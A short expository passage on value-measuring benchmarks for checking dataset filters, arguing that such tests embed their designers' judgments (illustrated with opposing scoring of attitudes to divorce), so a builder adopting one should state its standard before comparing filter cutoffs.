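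A benchmark that measures values directly would help a builder check whether a filter had the intended effect, but its designers have to decide which answers are good. If one test gives higher scores for disapproving of divorce and another for accepting it, the two could favour opposite cutoffs even though both measure attitudes accurately. A builder who uses either test adopts its designers' standard and should state it before comparing cutoffs.
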